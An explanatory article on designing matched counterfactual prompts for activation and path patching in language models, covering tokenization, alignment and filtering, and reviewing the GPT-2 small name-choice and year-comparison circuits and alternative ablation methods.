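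Putting 25 before 13 keeps the difference positive. With 13 first, it would be −12, and the minus sign could add a token to the answer. Replacing "25" with "31" gives an addition that, like 25 + 13, requires no carrying. Replacing it with "28" would give 28 + 13 = 41, which requires carrying a ten, so the pair would differ in the kind of calculation as well as in the number.

Some models split numbers into separate digits, so the next token is only the first digit of the answer. Replacing "25" with "21" changes the answer from 38 to 34, which starts with the same digit, so the logit difference at that token would be zero. Replacing it with "31" gives 44, which starts with a different digit. In an arithmetic experiment in *Failure by Interference*, Rai, Moran and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by leaving out two models that split numbers into digits and keeping all numbers and results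 between 0 and 500, so that each was a single token.

Length matters because patching copies an activation to the same position in the other prompt. If "retail price" replaces "sum", every later word moves one place to the right:

| Position | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | sum | of | 25 | and | 13 | ? | |
| With "price" | price | of | 25 | and | 13 | ? | |
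| With "retail price" | retail | price | of | 25 | and | 13 | ? |

A patch at position 6 now exchanges activations for "25" and "of", when it should compare "25" with "25". Li and Janson note that the activations at a position usually contain information about the token there and the tokens around it. Replacing them with activations from a different word can therefore give the model contradictory information and spoil the answer, even if neither word matters to the task. An easy fix here is to lengthen the original too, for example by comparing "the exact sum" with "the retail price".

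Li and Janson found some evidence for this when they replaced activations with ones from a randomly chosen prompt in the same dataset. The damage was relatively low on a task about years, where all prompts share one template, and relatively high on the Mary and John task, where the templates differ. The two tasks differ in other ways too, so the comparison does not show how much of the damage comes from alignment.

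Researchers often use only names that are single tokens. If a tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, splits a rare name in two, every later token shifts by one position, and the logit difference at the next token measures only the name's first token. Mueller and colleagues chose names that are single tokens in all the models they tested, and Haklay and colleagues did the same with the professions in WinoBias. The drawback is that this excludes unusual names from the experiment.

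A prompt that works for one model can fail for another because their tokenizers differ. In the year task, the prompt gives a starting year such as 1741 and ends with "17", which the model has to complete to make a later year. GPT-2 small was right every time in Haklay and colleagues' test, but Llama-3-8B scored 0%. Llama's tokenizer splits a four-digit year into three digits and one, so the model had presumably never seen a year written as two two-digit tokens. The 0% score therefore reflects how the prompt splits the year and does not show that the model cannot compare years.

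### Running the model and discarding pairs

A pair is only useful if the model responds to the edit as expected, so the researcher runs it on both prompts before patching anything. Mueller and colleagues advise choosing models that do well on both the original and the counterfactual prompts. Their results for arithmetic show how much this can restrict the choice:

| Model | Addition correct | Subtraction correct | Both correct, if errors are independent |
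|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 96% | 88% | 84% |
| Gemma-2 2B | 65% | 43% | 28% |
| Qwen-2.5 0.5B | 37% | 29% | 11% |
| GPT-2 small | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The last column multiplies the two accuracies to estimate how many pairs would remain when "sum" is changed to "difference". More may remain in practice, because the same numbers are probably difficult in both operations. Even so, GPT-2 small cannot be used for this experiment, and most of the pairs would probably be lost with the two models in between.

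The remaining pairs are the ones easy enough for the model to solve, so they are not a random sample. A circuit found on Gemma's remaining 28% would describe how the model calculates when it succeeds, and might not be active on the other pairs. Reporting how many pairs were left out lets readers judge how far the result applies.

Studies differ in how strictly they filter prompts by the model's answers. Haklay and colleagues kept only the names and years prompts that the model answered correctly, but set no similar condition for the counterfactuals. Rai and colleagues required only that the counterfactual's correct answer have a higher logit than the original's. This shows that the preference has reversed, although some third token might still be the model's top choice.

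The counterfactual with "price" has no correct answer, but the researcher can check whether the model's preference for 38 has disappeared. If the model still answers 38, it may be adding any two numbers joined by "and", and the replacement has not removed the operation.

When the behaviour under study is a mistake, discarding the prompts the model gets wrong would remove the examples that show it. Haklay and colleagues, for example, kept only the biased Winobias sentences that Llama-3-8B got wrong. More generally, the pairs to keep are those where the model shows the behaviour on the original prompt and responds to the edit in the counterfactual one.

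### Templates, balance and held-out prompts

A result from one pair may depend on that pair's wording, so Mueller and colleagues ask about each pair of numbers in six templates. In the running example, the symbolic "25 + 13 =" could be one of them. Each template should appear with the same range of numbers. If one had mostly small numbers and another mostly large ones, the numbers could cause differences that seem to come from the templates.

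The researcher should also use each word both in the original prompt and as the replacement. Suppose a model's logit for "12" is 1 higher than its logit for "38" regardless of the question, and the word for the operation adds 3 to the correct answer's logit. When "sum" is in the original prompt, the logit difference is 3 − 1 = 2. When "difference" is in the original prompt, 12 is correct and the logit difference is 3 + 1 = 4. The average, 3, is the effect of the operation word alone. Using only one direction would make that effect look too small or too large. Averaging over both directions also corrects for GPT-2 small's bias toward "John" over "Mary".

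Finally, the researcher sets aside some prompts and uses them only to test the finished explanation. Mueller and colleagues provide one set for finding the components, another for adjusting the method and two for testing. One test set is private, and for the Mary and John task it contains names and objects that do not appear in the public training and test sets. Rai and colleagues also used separate training, development and test sets, but all of them share the same templates. Success on their test set would show that a result holds for new numbers, but not that it holds for a new sentence. For the arithmetic example, it would be sensible to hold out some numbers and at least one complete template.

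### When the prompts have different lengths

Using several templates brings back the alignment problem. Even when each original aligns perfectly with its counterfactual, position 6 may be a number in one template and a preposition in another. The simplest solution is to use only one template. Another is to compare only positions that have the same role in every prompt. Wang and colleagues did this for the Mary and John task by marking five single-token roles, including each name and the last token.

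Automatic methods often avoid the problem by ignoring position. They measure the effect of each edge (a connection between two components) and add up its effects at all positions. Haklay and colleagues identified two difficulties with this. If an edge has an effect of 100 at one position and −100 at another, its effects add up to zero, so it appears unimportant. An edge with small effects at many positions can also outrank one that is crucial at a single position.

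They measured how often this happens in GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. Allowing effects at different positions to cancel changed 17.1% of the top 1% of edges. Repeating one method on different samples of prompts changed only 3.9%, so chance accounts for little of the difference. On the task about years, accounting for position produced circuits with far fewer edges but similar faithfulness, which is how much of the model's behaviour remains when everything outside the circuit is replaced.

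For prompts of different lengths, they group the tokens into labelled spans. In a sentence about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both get the label "Subject", although one is longer than the other. The complete list of labels is a schema. For arithmetic, it might consist of an opening, the operation, the first number, a linking word, the second number and an ending. The method then works as follows:

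1. Measure the effect of every edge at its actual position in each prompt.
2. Add up the effects of an edge that fall between the same two spans.
3. Average these totals over all the prompts and build a circuit from the strongest edges.
4. Convert the circuit back to the actual tokens of each prompt to test it.

The spans must appear in the same order in every prompt. "What is the sum of 25 and 13?" and "25 + 13 =" cannot share the arithmetic schema, because the operation comes before the numbers in one and between them in the other. Haklay and colleagues had the same problem with the two names in the Mary and John task, so they split the prompts into two sets by which name came first. A single schema would have had to put both names in one span, which would have mixed their effects.

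Labelled spans make different prompts comparable, but each original must still line up with its own counterfactual, because the method subtracts activations at matching positions within the pair.

### Pairs from published studies

Rai and colleagues kept the number of tokens fixed in a task about closing brackets. The model sees an unfinished line of Python such as `print(819` and has to supply `)`. Changing the line to `print(str(819` would require two closing brackets but add tokens, so they replaced the single opening bracket with a double one, giving `print((819`. The tokenizers they used treat the double bracket as one token, so the number of tokens stays the same. The correct answer changes from `)` to `))`.

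They also varied where the double bracket appeared and sometimes changed the number. Changing the number gave them more candidate pairs but added a second difference to each of those pairs. For some models and tasks, no counterfactual passed their test, so they relaxed it to have something to compare. They could not study tasks a model always failed, such as closing four brackets, where all four GPT-2 models scored 0%. The unusual double bracket is a smaller concern because Python accepts it, though a model has probably seen it less often than `print(str(`.

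*How Do LLMs Generate Contrastive Sentiments?* (Nguyen, Schlötterer and Seifert, 2026) puts both halves of the contrast in one prompt: "Positive: This movie is good. Negative: This movie is". The expected continuation is a word such as "bad". Reversing the labels and the adjective gives the opposite task, from negative to positive. The paper uses 100 word pairs in each direction and tests three prompt types, from labels and adjectives alone to complete sentences with an instruction.

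Adding "not" to the end of the prompt made "good" the expected word again and changed how one GPT-2 head, L10H1, affected the result. This head copies information from the original adjective, which hurts when the answer should be "bad" but helps after "not". The second version of the prompt suggests that the head preserves the original word, though a researcher who had only the first version might have concluded that it works against the task.

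Nguyen and colleagues did not patch activations between these prompts, so the extra token caused no problem. They measured how each component affected the logit difference, then changed the strength of selected heads. They also analysed the model's failures separately instead of discarding them. For patching, a smaller edit would change only the second label from "Negative" to "Positive". The prompts would have the same length if each label is a single token, and the expected adjective would change from negative to positive.

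Heimersheim and Janiak (2023) studied a task that uses Python docstrings, the descriptions that programmers write inside functions. Suppose a function has the arguments `size`, `colour` and `label`, and its docstring has already described the first two, so the next name should be `label`. Replacing `label` with `owner` in the function's definition changes the answer to `owner`, so the pair can show where the model represents the missing name.

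To study how the model selects the next argument, a researcher could instead replace `size` and `colour` in the docstring with names that are not in the definition. The model could then no longer match the names in the docstring to the list of arguments, but it might still count two descriptions and choose the third argument. If the answer remained `label`, that would be evidence for counting, whereas a weaker preference for `label` would suggest that the model relies on matching names.

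### Pairs written by language models

Writing pairs by hand is slow, and language models can do some of it. Nguyen and colleagues took the ten adjectives that a model predicted were most likely to follow prompts about a good or bad movie, then combined the positive and negative ones into pairs. Words chosen this way probably fit the sentence, but two paired words may not be exact opposites or equally common.

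They also had GPT-2 write complete counterfactuals for sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews, reversing the sentiment with as few changes as possible. They then tested whether a classifier assigned the opposite label and counted the changed tokens. Without intervention, fewer than half of the counterfactuals changed the classifier's label. When they amplified L7H5, a head that carries information about the requested sentiment, the share rose above 90%, while the number of changed tokens differed from the baseline by less than 10%.

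These checks help, but they are not enough for patching. A sentence can pass both and still differ in length from the original, or contain a second change that does not affect the classifier. The classifier may also respond to different words than the model under study does. Nguyen and colleagues wanted to improve the generated sentences and did not use them as patching pairs. A researcher who did would also have to compare the tokens position by position and run the model under study on both versions.

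Haklay and colleagues used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, to write the schemas and apply them to prompts. The model received three groups of five examples, wrote a schema for each group and then combined the three schemas. It had to apply the combined schema successfully to at least 80% of the 15 examples or start again.

Haklay and colleagues automatically checked that every span appeared in the right order and every token belonged to exactly one span. Between 92.4% and 100% of the results passed, depending on the task and model. People then compared the labels with their own, and agreement ranged from 81.5% to 100%. Labels can therefore have the right form but be in the wrong place. The researchers removed the invalid cases but kept the incorrect ones, because finding those automatically was not feasible. GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B did not pass often enough to be useful.

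The schemas improved when Claude also received scores for each token's importance to the model under study. In the task about years, Claude had grouped all four digits of the starting year in one span. With the scores, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the human researchers had done. The resulting circuits were about as faithful as those from the human schemas. This suggests that a language model asked to write counterfactuals should also receive information about the target model, because the text alone may not show which part of a word or number matters.

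### Tasks without a clean pair

Some questions cannot be studied with a matched pair. One of Li and Janson's three examples is the effect of a modifier that is either present or absent, as in "Paris is a city in the country of" and "Paris is not a city in the country of". The word "not" moves every later word over by one position, so patching would exchange "city" with "a" and "in" with "city". Adding a neutral word such as "indeed" to the other sentence would restore the alignment, but the pair would then compare "not" with "indeed" rather than with no modifier.

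Sentence order is also hard to test with a matched pair. "Make a left turn, then walk forward one block" leads to a different place from the same instructions in reverse. The two prompts can contain almost the same words, but the words at nearly every position differ. Labelled spans do not help, because they have to come in the same order in both prompts. Replacing "left" with "right" would give a well-matched pair, but it would test how the model represents direction, not order.

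The third example is misspelling. In "The correct spelling of the word umpire is", each word might be a single token. In Li and Janson's example, misspelling "spelling", "the" and "umpire" breaks them into seven pieces, so the prompt grows from eight tokens to twelve. A researcher could look for misspellings with the same number of tokens as the correct words, but these would leave out the effect being studied, which is how the model puts the pieces of a broken word back together.

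In all three cases, a researcher can still patch the last token, because it has the same role in both prompts. This can show whether information about the edit has reached the end, but not how it got there. Li and Janson expect the problem to grow as researchers move from templates to ordinary text and study broader abilities, such as grammatical correctness or reasoning about what other people believe. They propose replacing a component's activation with a fixed value, chosen to do the least damage, which does not require a second prompt.

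## Two circuits found this way: choosing a name and comparing years

Two studies of GPT-2 small used matched prompts to trace a chain of components from the words in a sentence to the answer. One explains how the model chooses between the names Mary and John, and the other explains how it completes a year so that the result is later than a year given earlier in the sentence. The studies date from 2022 and 2023, but researchers still use their tasks to test new methods. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which presents a software toolkit for finding circuits, calls the name task the most replicated in the field. *IBCircuit* (2026) compares a new search method with earlier ones on both tasks.

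### The name sentences and their averages

Wang and colleagues wrote each of their 15 templates in two versions, one with Mary first and one with John first. They filled the slots from a list of 100 English first names and a hand-made list of 20 common words for places and objects, all single tokens. Most templates describe a gift, but in two, John and Mary have a long argument and John then says something to Mary. A model can always get the right answer by finding all the names, discarding any name that occurs twice, and outputting the one that is left. The researchers looked for the attention heads that carry out these steps.

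The study removed a head by replacing its output with an average over many sentences. An average keeps whatever the sentences have in common and blurs whatever differs, so the choice of sentences determines what the removal takes away. In the Mary and John sentences, the names vary, but one name always repeats. An average over those sentences would still carry the information that a name repeats, so the heads that detect the repetition would seem unimportant. An early version of the study used such averages and had this problem.

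They therefore took the averages from sentences with three unrelated names. These sentences were the reference distribution, the set of counterfactual prompts whose activations replace the originals. The averages contain no information about a repetition or any particular name, but they preserve the information that a name stood at a certain place and that another should come next.

Each average also had to use sentences from a single template. The third token of "Then, John and Mary went" is "John", because the comma counts as a token, but the third token of "After John and Mary went" is "and". Averaging over both would mix a name with a conjunction. Within a template, the third token always has the same grammatical role, so only the names, places and objects are averaged out. Each average used about seven sentences, according to Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) in *Transformer Circuit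 Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. With so few sentences, the averages probably kept some trace of the names.

### Path patching

Replacing a head's output affects every later component that reads it. If LD falls by 2, the head may have promoted "Mary" directly, or it may have supplied information to a later head that did. Wang and colleagues wanted to tell these apart, so they developed path patching, which changes only the connection between a sender (the head under study) and a receiver (the logits or an input of a later head). It takes four runs:

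1. Run the model on the counterfactual prompt and save the activations.
2. Run it on the original prompt and save those too.
3. Run the original again with every head fixed at its original value, except the sender, which gets its counterfactual value. Record what now reaches the receiver.
4. Run the original once more, give the receiver the recorded input, and let everything after it recompute.

Because the other heads stay fixed in the third run, the change can reach the receiver only directly or through MLPs, which recompute. The change in LD in the fourth run therefore measures the effect of one connection. Wang and colleagues averaged it over more than 200 pairs of sentences. If replacing the head everywhere lowers LD by 2 but replacing its connection to the logits lowers it by only 0.1, the head affects LD mainly through later heads.

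Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues later generalized the method in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023). Its main drawback is the amount of computation it takes, because every connection needs its own runs. In *APP*, Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025) reduced the computation by between 60% and 93% by first discarding heads that seemed unimportant, based partly on how little their activations differed between the two prompts.

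### From the answer back to the names

Wang and colleagues first found the heads that directly affected the logits. They then made those heads the receivers, looked for the heads that affected them, and repeated this process back towards the names. They found 26 heads in seven classes. The table uses the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to".

| Class | Heads | Works at | Attends mainly to | Connection that exposed it |
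|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name movers | L9H6, L9H9, L10H0 | Last token | "Mary" | To the logits |
| Negative name movers | L10H7, L11H10 | Last token | "Mary" | To the logits |
| S-inhibition heads | L7H3, L7H9, L8H6, L8H10 | Last token | Second "John" | To the name movers' queries |
| Duplicate-token heads | L0H1, L0H10, L3H0 | Second "John" | First "John" | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
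| Induction heads | L5H5, L5H8, L5H9, L6H9 | Second "John" | "went", after the first "John" | To the S-inhibition heads' values or keys |
| Previous-token heads | L2H2, L4H11 | "went" | First "John" | To the induction heads' keys |
| Backup name movers | Eight heads in layers 9 to 11 | Last token | Varies | To the logits, with the name movers removed |

Every connection in the table came to light through the same replacement, the sentence with three unrelated names. Only the sender and receiver changed.

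The name movers produce the answer. Replacing their connection to the logits lowered LD sharply, and on average they gave "Mary" 59% of their attention. To check whether they copy names in general, Wang and colleagues passed the representation of a name through each head's weights and looked at which tokens the result would promote. The name itself was among the top five more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. The negative name movers lower the logit of the name they attend to. Wang and colleagues suggest that this may keep the model from being too confident when it is wrong, but they did not test this.

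A head that copies names could just as well copy "John", so something must direct it to "Mary". The weight a head gives to an earlier token depends on how well a query computed at the current token matches a key computed at the earlier one. The head then copies a value from that earlier token. Wang and colleagues found four heads that affect the name movers' queries. When they replaced all four heads' connections to those queries together, the name movers' attention shifted from "Mary" towards the first "John". They called these heads S-inhibition heads because they inhibit attention to the subject, the person who gives.

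These heads could be marking John by name or by where he first appears in the sentence. The three-name sentences change both, so they can't show which one the heads use. Wang and colleagues therefore made narrower edits, ran the model on each edited sentence, and patched only the S-inhibition heads' output into the run on the original sentence. The names in brackets show the order in the edited sentence. The original order is Mary, John, John.

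| Name information | Place of the first mention kept | Place exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Same repeated name | 3.55 (Mary, John, John) | −0.99 (John, Mary, John) |
| Unrelated name | 2.45 (Alice, Bob, Bob) | −1.96 (Bob, Alice, Bob) |
| Names reversed | 1.77 (John, Mary, Mary) | −3.16 (Mary, John, Mary) |

The numbers are the resulting LDs. Exchanging the place reverses the model's preference even when the name information is correct, whereas an unrelated name in the right place lowers LD by only about a third. A simple sum fits all six results with an average error of 7% of the original LD:

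LD ≈ 2.31 · place + 0.99 · name

Here place is 1 when kept and −1 when exchanged, and name is 1, 0 and −1 in the top, middle and bottom rows. The place signal probably encodes relative position, because patching from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two mentions of the subject did not change LD.

The duplicate-token and induction heads supply the position information. Patching their output from sentences with an altered position had at least 88% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads, while patching it from sentences with other names in the same positions had less than 8%. The induction heads' role is unexpected because in a text such as "A B … A" they normally help predict "B". Here the previous-token heads mark "went" as the word after the first "John", which lets the induction heads find "went" from the second "John". But the useful information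 they pass on is the position of the first "John", not the word "went".

For most of these classes, Wang and colleagues also had evidence that did not depend on the name sentences. They gave the model 100 random tokens, then the same 100 again. L0H1 and L3H0 were among the three heads that attended most to a token's earlier occurrence, and L5H5 and L6H9 were among the five that attended most to the token that followed that occurrence. But L0H10 showed no such pattern, so its label as a duplicate-token head is less certain.

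### How well the name circuit explains the behaviour

The first test measured the circuit's faithfulness. With all other heads set to their three-name averages, LD fell by 0.46 from 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the original LD. The MLPs stayed active throughout, so the circuit describes only the attention heads. The task also depends on the MLPs, since removing all of those after the first layer lowered LD to −1.1.

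A faithful circuit may still be missing components, for example if the model has two parallel mechanisms and the circuit contains only one. The completeness test checks for this by removing the same heads from both the circuit and the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform similarly. The 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues tested a sample. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads produced only small gaps between the circuit and the model. A search that added heads one at a time to widen the gap found subsets that raised it to as much as 3.09, almost as large as the original LD. One of these subsets contained two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head. The circuit therefore failed the test, but because the subsets mix heads from different classes, they do not show what is missing.

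To test minimality, the researchers checked whether every head in the circuit was necessary. For each head, they looked for a set of other heads to remove first, so that its own contribution would show. With the other three induction heads gone, removing L5H5 lowered LD from 2.12 to 0.97. Every head passed, although the threshold was a change of only 1% of the original LD. Two of the backup heads barely reached it, with a change from 0.45 to 0.41.

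A simpler circuit shows why faithfulness is not enough. It had 13 heads, with no negative or backup name movers and only two heads each for induction and duplicate tokens. Its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's, closer than the 26-head circuit's, but removing heads at random quickly showed that it was incomplete. The search for the worst subsets found similarly large gaps for both circuits.

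Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model discards whichever name is repeated, repeating Mary should cause errors. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the share of cases in which the model preferred "John" rose from 0.7% to 23.4%. Inserting the same sentence about John reduced the errors to 0.4%, so the extra sentence alone was not the cause. They acknowledge that someone could have found this weakness without the circuit, but the result supports their account of how the model uses repetition.

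Later work found that the 87% figure depends on the method and the sentences used to measure it. Miller and colleagues found that it drops if the replacements come from a single three-name sentence instead of an average, and rises as more sentences go into the average. Replacing connections instead of whole heads gave a median well above 100%. The score was also higher when the repeated name came first. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) reports subtle differences between the mechanisms for the two name orders, which the original study had pooled. Scores also varied widely between individual sentences, and a few reached tens of thousands of percent, presumably because the model's own LD was close to zero there. The average can therefore be near 87% even if the circuit and the model behave quite differently on many sentences.

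The model's mistakes are one such case. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, tested the circuit on 100,000 sentences, and GPT-2 small got 884 of them wrong. With three-name averages from the same template, the circuit agreed with the model on 99.5% of the sentences the model got right but only 15.2% of those it got wrong. They scored only the two names, so the circuit gave the correct answer on the other 84.8% of the model's errors. In a separate test, adding 63 combinations of heads and positions raised agreement on errors from 14.2% to 75.1% and lowered agreement on correct answers by 0.41 percentage points.

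Many of these errors depended on the object. The added heads take in information from that word, and when Zhang and colleagues gave them activations for "snack" in place of the actual object, such as "bone", this restored the right name in 107 of the 137 newly reproduced errors. The original evaluation could hardly have shown this, because its averages blur everything that varies within a template, including the object as well as the names. Heads outside the circuit therefore lost the information that was misleading the model. The circuit describes well how GPT-2 small gets the answer right but explains its errors poorly.

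### Comparing years

*How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023) used the same method on sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1745 to the year 17". GPT-2 small splits 1745 into "17" and "45", so the next token should be a number from 46 to 99. The sentences used 120 nouns for things that last, such as "siege" and "friendship", with starting years between the 12th and 18th centuries.

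There are many correct answers here, so a difference between two logits would not capture the behaviour. They used a difference in total probability instead:

probability difference = P(endings above 45) − P(endings of 45 or below)

GPT-2 small scored 81.7% on average over 10,000 sentences. A model that always answered "99" would score higher without using the year, so a second score, P(46) − P(44), measures how sharply the probability rises at the boundary. This averaged 6.0%, which shows that the output depends on the starting year.

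The counterfactual changes the first year from 1745 to 1701 and leaves everything else alone. The sentence is still about a war that lasted from one year to another, and the answer is still a later year. But 1701 rules out almost no endings. Of the 99 endings from 01 to 99, 98 come after 1701, while only 54 come after 1745. Using 1700 would remove the lower bound completely, but GPT-2 small encodes 1700 as a single token, so every later token would shift position. With 1701, a component that responds to the starting year will promote any ending after 01, including those from 02 to 45 that are wrong for 1745, so the probability difference falls. The edit has less effect when the original year is early. If the war began in 1705, only four endings would be valid for one prompt but not the other.

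Using path patching, Hanna and colleagues first found the MLPs in layers 8 to 11 and one attention head, L9H1. Tracing back from the MLPs, they found six more heads in layers 5 to 8. An MLP at the last token has no direct access to the earlier token "45". The circuit's heads supply this information by attending from the last token to "45". Their output promotes "45" itself, which is not a valid answer but gives the later layers the year to compare against.

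The MLPs do the comparing. To see what each one adds, Hanna and colleagues multiplied its output by the matrix that produces the logits, a method known as the logit lens. Layers 9 and 10 promote the years after the starting year. Layer 11 promotes roughly the first 50 of them, as though limiting how long an event can last. Layer 8 mostly promotes the starting year, which made its role unclear until path patching separated its two routes to the answer:

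| MLP | Loss from replacing its connection to the logits | Loss from replacing its connections to later MLPs |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 8 | 14% | 39% |
| Layer 9 | 28% | 32% |
| Layer 10 | 56% | 16% |

Layer 8 thus mainly prepares the input for the others, while layer 10 mostly affects the answer directly. Each neuron in layer 10 promotes a fixed pattern of years, and its activation only makes that pattern stronger or weaker, so no single neuron makes the comparison. The ten most important of the layer's 3,072 neurons together produce a rough version of "greater than", and adding more makes the boundary sharper.

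How the MLPs do this is less certain. When Hanna and colleagues reduced the MLPs' inputs to two dimensions, the starting years lay in order around a curve, but there is little evidence that the comparison depends on this arrangement. Removing those dimensions hardly affected the model. Removing all the information about the year that a linear method could extract from the heads' output lowered the probability difference only from 81.7% to 64.7%.

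To test the circuit, they fed the sentence with the original year through the circuit's connections and the sentence with 1701 through the rest of the model. The probability difference was 72.7%, about 89% of the full model's score. When they swapped the two sentences, it was −36.6%, so most of the probability went to years that were too early. The circuit is therefore necessary for the task and largely sufficient for it.

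The edit seems to do slightly more than move the lower bound, because the heads also attend less to the last two digits when these are "01". Taking the queries and keys, which determine where the heads attend, from the 1701 sentence reduced performance by 15% compared with the main circuit. The comparison therefore partly measures a change in where the heads attend, as well as the effect of the different year.

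### Other sentences that use the year circuit

Hanna and colleagues then tested the circuit on other sentence forms, with various starting years. The last column shows how much of the model's performance remained when only the original circuit received the actual starting year.

| Sentence, with 1745 as the example | What the model predicts | Performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| "The war started in the year 1745 and ended in the year 17" | Later years, correctly | 98.8% |
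| "The price of that gem ranges from $ 1745 to $ 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | 88.9% |
| "1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 1745, 17" | Higher numbers, correctly | 67.8% |
| "The war ended in the year 1745 and started in the year 17" | Later years, wrongly | Over 90% |
| "The war lasted from the year 745 BC to the year 7" | Higher numbers, wrongly | Over 90% |

The price example is good evidence that the circuit is not specific to dates or to the word "lasted". For the list of numbers, the model used the whole circuit but also needed one more MLP and two more heads, which brought the figure to 90.3%. In the two wrong cases, the model uses the same circuit, so it gives a larger number when the answer should be a smaller one.

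GPT-2 small also did not use the circuit on some sentences where it would have helped. After "1745 is smaller than 17", it always predicted "45". Given a decreasing list, it spread its predictions about evenly on either side of the last number instead of continuing downwards. In these cases it relied on a different set of heads and MLPs.

This makes it hard to say that the model has learned the concept of "greater than". Hanna and colleagues point out that the circuit could be a lookup table, in which the heads supply a year and the MLPs promote the years they have memorised as later. They place the mechanism between memorisation and general mathematical ability. The tests on other sentences support that view, because the circuit works with prices but also runs when the sentence calls for the opposite comparison.

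### How the two edits differ

With three unrelated names, the sentence has no correct recipient for the model to identify. With 1701, the model still has a valid task and presumably makes the same kind of comparison with a different number. The name edit therefore exposes the components that detect the repetition as well as those that handle the names, while the year edit exposes only components that respond to which year the sentence gives.

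Changing the year cannot reveal what triggers the comparison. Both prompts contain "lasted from … to", so the contribution of a component that recognises this wording cancels out. That component is needed to explain why the circuit also runs on "ended in … and started in". Finding it would require a pair of prompts with the same year but different wording, one that triggers the comparison and one that does not, such as "1745 is smaller than 17". These prompts differ in structure and length, so they would be much harder to align.

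In an appendix, Hanna and colleagues recommend that a counterfactual differ from the original by one or two tokens, belong to the same kind of task and have a different correct answer. The three-name sentences meet none of these conditions, though they were well suited to finding the whole mechanism. The 1701 sentence does not quite meet the last condition either, because every ending that is correct for 1745 is also correct for 1701.

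The two faithfulness figures, 87% and about 89%, come from different tests, so they do not show which circuit is the better explanation. Wang and colleagues replaced whole heads with averages and left the MLPs running. Hanna and colleagues replaced individual connections, including those of the MLPs, with values from a single matched sentence. They describe this as a difficult test because most of the model receives input that pushes it towards the wrong answer.

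*What Survives Distillation?* (2026) looked for both circuits in DistilGPT-2, a smaller model trained to imitate GPT-2. It reports that this model kept 87.7% of the performance on years but lost the name circuit entirely. But the study looked for the year comparison in attention heads, while Hanna and colleagues had found it in the MLPs, so the result is weak evidence about whether the original mechanism survived.

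Later studies often keep the tasks but change the edits. Andersen and colleagues replaced only the second "John", giving "When John and Mary went to the store, Alex bought a drink for". This edit removes the repetition but keeps both possible answers in the sentence. For the year task, they kept the "01" edit but patched only attention heads, so their search could find the heads that carry the starting year but not the MLPs that compare it with the possible endings.

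## Word replacement compared with noise, zeros and averages

Most of the experiments so far took their replacement activations from sentences with different words. Researchers also use random noise, zeros, learned constants and averages over a task's ordinary prompts. None of these needs a matched second prompt, but each removes different information, so they can lead to different conclusions about the same component.

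### What each method does

GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, should complete "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" with "Paris". Replacing the landmark with "Kinkakuji Temple" gives an equally ordinary sentence whose answer is "Kyoto".

Meng and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, kept the landmark's name in the prompt and added Gaussian noise to its embeddings, with three times the standard deviation of the model's token embeddings. They then used denoising, which means restoring activations from the original run, to see which ones brought the right answer back. The noisy embedding corresponds to no word. If the noise is independent of the embedding, the sum has √(1² + 3²) ≈ 3.2 times the usual standard deviation, and the original word accounts for a tenth of the variance.

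Zero ablation leaves the prompt unchanged and sets a component's output to zero, which may be far from any value the component produces. Suppose a head always adds between 4 and 6 to one number in the residual stream, and later layers depend on a value in that range. Setting the head's output to zero then disrupts those layers, even if they work equally well with any value between 4 and 6.

A dataset average would insert something like 5. It preserves what the prompts share, as Wang and colleagues' per-template averages did, but it can be a value that no prompt produces. If an activation is 1 for landmarks in Paris and −1 for landmarks in Kyoto, its average is 0. A later layer that squares this number would output 0, although it outputs 1 for every real landmark.

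Optimal ablation, which Li and Janson introduced, uses the constant that hurts performance least:

a* = argmin_a E_{x∼D} [ L( M_A(x, a), M(x) ) ]

Here x is a prompt from the dataset D, M(x) is the model's normal output, and M_A(x, a) is its output when component A has the value a. L measures how much the two outputs differ, and E averages this over the dataset. The component's importance is the loss that remains at the best constant, a*. The search for a* starts from the dataset average and uses gradient descent to adjust it in small steps that lower the loss.

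Suppose a component's activation is 2 on three prompts and 10 on a fourth, and the loss is the distance between the real activation and its replacement. Replacing the activation with zero gives an average loss of 4. The dataset average, which is 4, gives a loss of 3, and the optimal constant, which is 2, gives a loss of 2. Drawing the replacement at random from the four prompts also gives an average loss of 3. A replacement that ignores the prompt cannot beat the optimal constant on average, even if it is random, because each possible draw is a constant that does no better than the optimal one. Activations from a matched counterfactual can have a lower loss than the optimal constant because they still depend on the original prompt.

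### Lost information and false information

A replacement can do harm in two ways, which Li and Janson call deletion and spoofing. Deletion removes information the model needs. Spoofing adds false information, so the model treats the Eiffel Tower as another landmark or has to process a combination of signals that never occurred in training. Only the harm from deletion shows what the component contributed.

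The comparison used the attention heads and MLPs of GPT-2 small on the Mary and John task. The middle column shows how much smaller the loss from optimal ablation was than the loss from each other method.

| Replacement | Optimal loss as a share of this method's loss (median component) | Rank correlation with the counterfactual |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Activation from a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
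| Average over three-name sentences | 31.7% | 0.833 |
| Dataset average | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Three-name counterfactual | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

A constant carries no information about the individual prompt, so the optimal constant removes as much of that information as zero does. For the median component, about 89% of the damage from zero must therefore come from spoofing. The counterfactual does much less damage than zero, presumably because it shares most of its words with the original and so creates fewer contradictions. The optimal constant ranks the components in nearly the same order as the counterfactual does, without a second prompt.

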